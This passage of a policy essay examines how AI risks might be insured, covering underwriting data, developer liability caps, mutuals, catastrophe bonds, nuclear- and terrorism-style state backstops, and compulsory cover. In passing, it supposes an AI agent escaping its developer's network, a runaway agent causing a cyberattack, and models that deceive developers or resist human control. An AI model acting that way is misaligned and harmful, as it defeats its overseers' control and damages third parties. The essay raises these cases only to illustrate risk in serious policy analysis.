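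Trout and colleagues contrast the 45% with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys are not directly comparable, because the Lloyd's survey defined AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars. The Lloyd's results contain a better reason for concern. In a scenario about professional firms that give clients faulty AI advice, 33% of underwriters did not know whether the firms tested their systems adequately, yet 89% rated the firms' risk management as adequate. Only six to 19 people answered on each scenario the association published, so the percentages are rough. But many respondents found the questions hard because insurers collect little information about how their clients use AI.

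Cyber insurance grew in a similar way. Insurers relied on annual questionnaires, which customers often answered incorrectly, and an underwriter who demanded better security risked losing the sale to a less strict competitor. Trout and colleagues argue that earlier minimum standards might have reduced the surge in ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Tech Policy Press gives insurers more credit, arguing that their nervousness in the 2010s helped make multi-factor login standard. But security experts already understood that safeguard, while AI underwriters still have to find out which safeguards work.

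The strongest evidence that careful underwriting pays comes from loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap between the five best and five worst widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to better selection of customers and better security advice. But the groups were sorted by their results, and with only five at each end, luck and differences in customers would also produce a gap. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. That is encouraging, although insured firms may have been more careful to begin with.

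Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers have made their customers much safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, extend this doubt to AI. They point to a 2025 California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, rather than focusing on making them liable for harm. Trout and colleagues give a reason for such rules. They cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging findings after an incident, because a frank report could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Insurers then lose the information they need to prevent the next incident.

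AI cover does not yet have a comparable record. None of the announcements from Armilla, Atrium or ElevenLabs gives a loss ratio or describes a paid claim. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* does report that one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 Gallagher survey had clients with AI-linked losses. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told S&P Global that traditional insurers were already paying such claims under silent cover. Those payments don't show whether the new AI policies are priced correctly.

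### From small claims to catastrophes

Trout and colleagues hope that insuring businesses that use AI will prepare insurers to cover model developers against extreme losses. Some of the work would carry over, because insurers would have trained auditors and claims staff and learned which tests predict trouble. If adjusters traced a dozen small claims to the same fault in a model, they could warn other customers before the fault caused a larger loss.

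An insurer would learn much less about the chance of a catastrophe from several profitable years. If one shared fault had a 1% chance each year of hitting every customer, an insurer that sold AI policies for five years would have a 95% chance of never seeing it. In that case, its loss ratio would be the same as if the danger did not exist.

Testing customers one at a time has the same limitation. A hundred agents can each pass a test and all fail the next day if the developer changes the model they run on. Large groups of interacting agents may also fail in ways that no single agent would. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

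The upstream exclusion makes the record even less informative, because it keeps the losses that most resemble a catastrophe out of the insurer's accounts. If a model update proved disastrous, an insurer with that exclusion could still report an excellent loss ratio that year while its customers paid for the damage themselves.

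## Who would pay for a catastrophe: developers, a mutual or the state

When an insurer excludes failures at model developers, its customers can try to recover their losses from the developer, but their contracts usually limit how much they can recover. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. Its rivals offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A firm that pays $50,000 a year could therefore recover at most $50,000. People with no contract, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a runaway AI agent, could sue for their full losses, but they would collect only what the developer and its insurers could pay.

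### What developers can insure

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for AI risks through the broker Aon, although people familiar with the policy disagreed about the amount. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model developers. Even the full $300 million would cover only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright deal. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of that settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

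Anthropic warns in its October 2026 share prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Liberty's head of cyber insurance called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*).

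The prospectus is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list remote dangers to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But Anthropic buys this insurance and knows what insurers will sell, so the prospectus is better evidence about insurers' capacity.

In a 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout estimates that a company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover. Alphabet and Microsoft each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay that much themselves, but younger developers might not be able to. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business sets up to insure itself. A captive can organise its parent's savings and buy reinsurance, but the parent supplies its capital, so a disaster that bankrupted the parent would probably exhaust the captive too.

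### A mutual and catastrophe bonds

Under a proposal by Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers would pay the first part of a catastrophic loss, investors in catastrophe bonds or a mutual owned by the AI developers would pay the next, and the state would pay the rest.

In a mutual, the developers would in effect insure one another. The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts a case in which the institute's warnings about a utility went unheeded. The institute then sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An ordinary insurer can raise a premium but rarely has that kind of power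 over a company's management.

An AI mutual would have very few members, however. If five developers owned one with no reserves and a member caused a $20 billion loss, each would owe $4 billion, probably just as investors were abandoning the industry. The case for a mutual is therefore stronger for preventing accidents than for paying for them. Developers have the expertise to inspect each other, and an accident at one would damage the reputation of all. But they compete fiercely, whereas American nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and so had less reason to hide their engineering from each other.

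Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, whose money an insurer places in a trust. If a defined disaster occurs, the trust pays claims and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back, with high interest for taking the risk. The money is available from the start, whereas a mutual may only have a promise to collect it from members, but having it ready also makes it expensive. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

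Trout and colleagues are doubtful about the hope that bond prices would reveal how likely investors think an AI disaster is. They argue that investors know much less than the developers and that somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond.

### What the nuclear and terrorism laws promise

The most commonly cited precedent for a state layer is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which arranged compensation for nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors together pay about another $13 billion, which they owe only after the accident.

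For large commercial reactors, the Act caps total liability at the sum of the first two layers, and victims cannot recover anything above the cap from the operator. If the damage exceeds the cap, the President must send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress undertakes to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but the Act sets aside no money for this compensation.

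The original Act committed the federal government to cover up to $500 million per accident. The government phased out this commitment for large reactors as the industry's layer of cover grew. Operators paid a fee for the federal cover, but the fee depended on the reactor's maximum power, so a careless operator paid no more than a careful one with a reactor of the same power.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 is more generous. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism. Many loans required terrorism cover, and without it, according to Trout and colleagues, construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly. Congress made insurers offer the cover and agreed to share the cost. Under terms in force since 2020, the programme applies once the Treasury has certified an act of terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays losses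 equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of policy. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until the year's insured losses reach $100 billion.

The table shows how each arrangement would divide a $40 billion AI loss. The terrorism row assumes that the whole loss is insured and that the insurers' initial shares add up to $10 billion.

| Arrangement | Private insurers | AI companies | Government | Unfunded |
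|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme, developer has a $300 million policy | $0.3 billion | The developer at fault, until its money runs out | No commitment | Whatever remains |
| Today's nuclear rules, with the same amounts | $0.5 billion | $13 billion, shared across the industry | Congress decides afterwards | $26.5 billion unless Congress acts |
| Terrorism rules | $16 billion | Nothing under the programme | $24 billion | None |

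A law copied from today's nuclear rules would therefore leave about two-thirds of this loss unfunded. The "Price-Anderson for AI" proposal is unclear unless its supporters say whether the state's part is a binding promise.

### Whether to legislate before or after the data

Gregory Allen's September 2026 CSIS paper urges Congress to prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and state regulators would map which losses businesses cannot insure. Federal money would pay only after the industry's money ran out, so that insurers and developers still had money at risk. The paper recommends the nuclear law as the better template, though elsewhere it calls the same idea a terrorism-style backstop.

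Allen also sees limits to the nuclear comparison. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, so an accident is easy to identify. A faulty AI model could harm thousands of firms in different industries, and insurers might argue for years over whether those losses were one event. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion because the policies excluded acts of war, and they did not settle until 2024. Allen therefore wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them.

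Waiting for data is also risky, because insurers may suddenly withdraw cover after a disaster, as they did in 2001. Trout and colleagues warn that the damage can then spread far beyond the industries directly hit. They suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars. They therefore want the insurance industry to start preparing now, and say that a state layer above private cover would protect against a sudden withdrawal. A database of mostly small incidents could help Congress decide where ordinary insurance ends, but it probably couldn't be used to price the state's layer.

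Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argue that worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But this overlooks that a guarantee can change how developers and their investors behave from the day Congress grants it, even if nobody ever makes a claim.

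### Subsidy and moral hazard

If the state pays for the worst losses, developers have less reason to prevent them. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. The Treasury must recover some payments later through surcharges on commercial policies, so "straight" is a slight overstatement. But the surcharge is the same percentage for well-protected and badly protected buildings, so it does little to reward precautions.

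Supporters of a backstop reply that the moral hazard already exists. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, whether it causes $60 billion of damage or $600 billion. Governments also cannot credibly promise to leave the victims of a huge disaster without help. On this view, the state already provides free insurance and might as well charge for it and attach safety conditions.

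The reply works only if the charge reflects the risk and the state compensates victims without rescuing the company at fault. If a backstop also protected the developer's shareholders, they would have less to fear from a disaster than they do today.

A cap on liability, which the nuclear law includes, raises the same worry. Trout would make developers liable for AI catastrophes without proof of negligence, make them the only parties that victims could sue, and cap what they owe. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets and make insurance compulsory. Victims could then recover more than under unlimited liability, where a developer's bankruptcy limits what they receive. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would lead to more safety work, and expects it mainly to make companies build less.

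### How a state could set the price

A government agency would find an AI catastrophe at least as hard to price as an insurer would, since AI companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) accepts this objection and proposes getting around it by requiring developers to buy government cover for each large training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on experts' estimates of how likely various disasters are.

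The experts, including the developers' own staff, would answer a regular survey and predict how others would answer. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose respondents expect 20% of the group to put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 1,000. If 30% do, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If only 10% do, it scores about −0.69. If most others answer honestly, each person does best by answering honestly too.

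Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout proposes ignoring a company's own answers when calculating its fee, fining companies that collude, and making sure independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

The survey can reward experts for answering honestly, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. If they all sincerely believe the same wrong number, the method pays them for agreeing on it, and there is no record of past disasters to check it against. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

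The fees would pay for safety research under a matching formula called quadratic funding. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If only one developer contributes, giving $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several companies find useful but none wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too.

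### Compulsory cover

In a 2025 article, Trout proposes relying more on private insurers. A few leading developers would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including chemical, biological and nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Only financially strong insurers would qualify, and developers could not use captive insurers that cover nobody else. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's.

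The captive rule is meant to put outsiders' money at risk. A captive insurer belongs to the developer, so it is unlikely to tell the developer to delay a profitable model. Trout expects that without the rule, the richest companies would insure themselves, leaving smaller rivals to look for cover that hardly any insurer sells. A broad mandate with limits of about $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention across many small risks and probably exclude catastrophes.

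Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover at 6–10% of the limit per year. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, but Trout expects the market to fail well below that limit, somewhere above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If they did not, it could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators can set up when ordinary cover is unavailable.

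Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on the size of a company's operations and the industries that use its models, would discourage the company from expanding too fast. That is a reasonable defence of charging developers, but premiums set this way would do little to reward the more careful ones. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could help by giving insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

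### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would use the courts to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk. If an AI system caused a small harm that could have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's network and costs another company $1 million. If the jury finds that such an escape had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, it could add $100 million. The developer would pay while it still had money, and the government would not need to price the risk in advance.

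Trout (2024) objects that this would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 100 times the compensation. Trout also argues that useful near misses may be rare, that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making safer models.

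The objection about juries' estimates applies in part to Trout's scheme, because the surveyed experts would have to estimate the same unknown probability. A regular survey of many specialists would probably give steadier answers than separate juries, but developers would still pay for dangers that might not exist. Weil's method has the advantage of applying only after an incident, but it would do nothing about a catastrophe that came without warning.

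Larger punitive damages would also make developers harder to insure, since nobody could predict them. In a July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues note that limiting such damages would make liability more insurable, but that Weil, who is listed as a co-author, wants to expand them.

### Extinction

Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate and nobody to pay. As Trout points out, that includes governments, so no backstop, however large, could insure against it. The fee could still be justified as a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm an activity is expected to cause others. A developer that had to pay it before training a model would have a reason to make the model safer or not to train it, and the money could fund safety research.

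The difficulty is the size of the fee. If the government valued each American life at $10 million, roughly the figure its agencies have used when assessing safety rules, 340 million lives would come to $3.4 quadrillion. For a training run with a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the fee would be $3.4 billion, which a large developer might pay. At one in 10,000, it would be $340 billion, which would amount to a ban.

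Expert estimates vary much more widely than that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to Nolan. Even if 1,000 training runs shared the 10% risk equally, the fee for each would be about $340 billion. No company could pay that, so anyone who accepts Amodei's estimate should probably ask whether to allow the training.

Trout, writing alone and with colleagues, makes a more modest argument that insurance against smaller disasters could also reduce the risk of extinction, because some of the causes are the same. Better methods for detecting a model that deceives its developer might prevent both a $10 billion accident and something far worse. But screening users for would-be bioterrorists would do little about a model that resisted human control, so the benefit depends on which precautions insurers require.

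### Bills and official proposals

The CSIS paper reviews the main American AI bills up to August 2026 and mentions no catastrophe backstop or compulsory insurance for developers in any of them. The draft Great American AI Act, which members of both parties released in June, would require large developers to hire licensed inspectors every six months and would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Connecticut has passed a law to license similar inspectors from July 2027, and Ohio and California have considered comparable bills. These measures might give insurers better information, but they do not provide money for victims.

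China has gone further in official policy. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in AI and other priority industries, with pilots in three regions. The stated purpose is to speed up the adoption of new technology. As CSIS describes them, the guidelines neither specify the size of the reserves nor commit the state to paying for an AI catastrophe.
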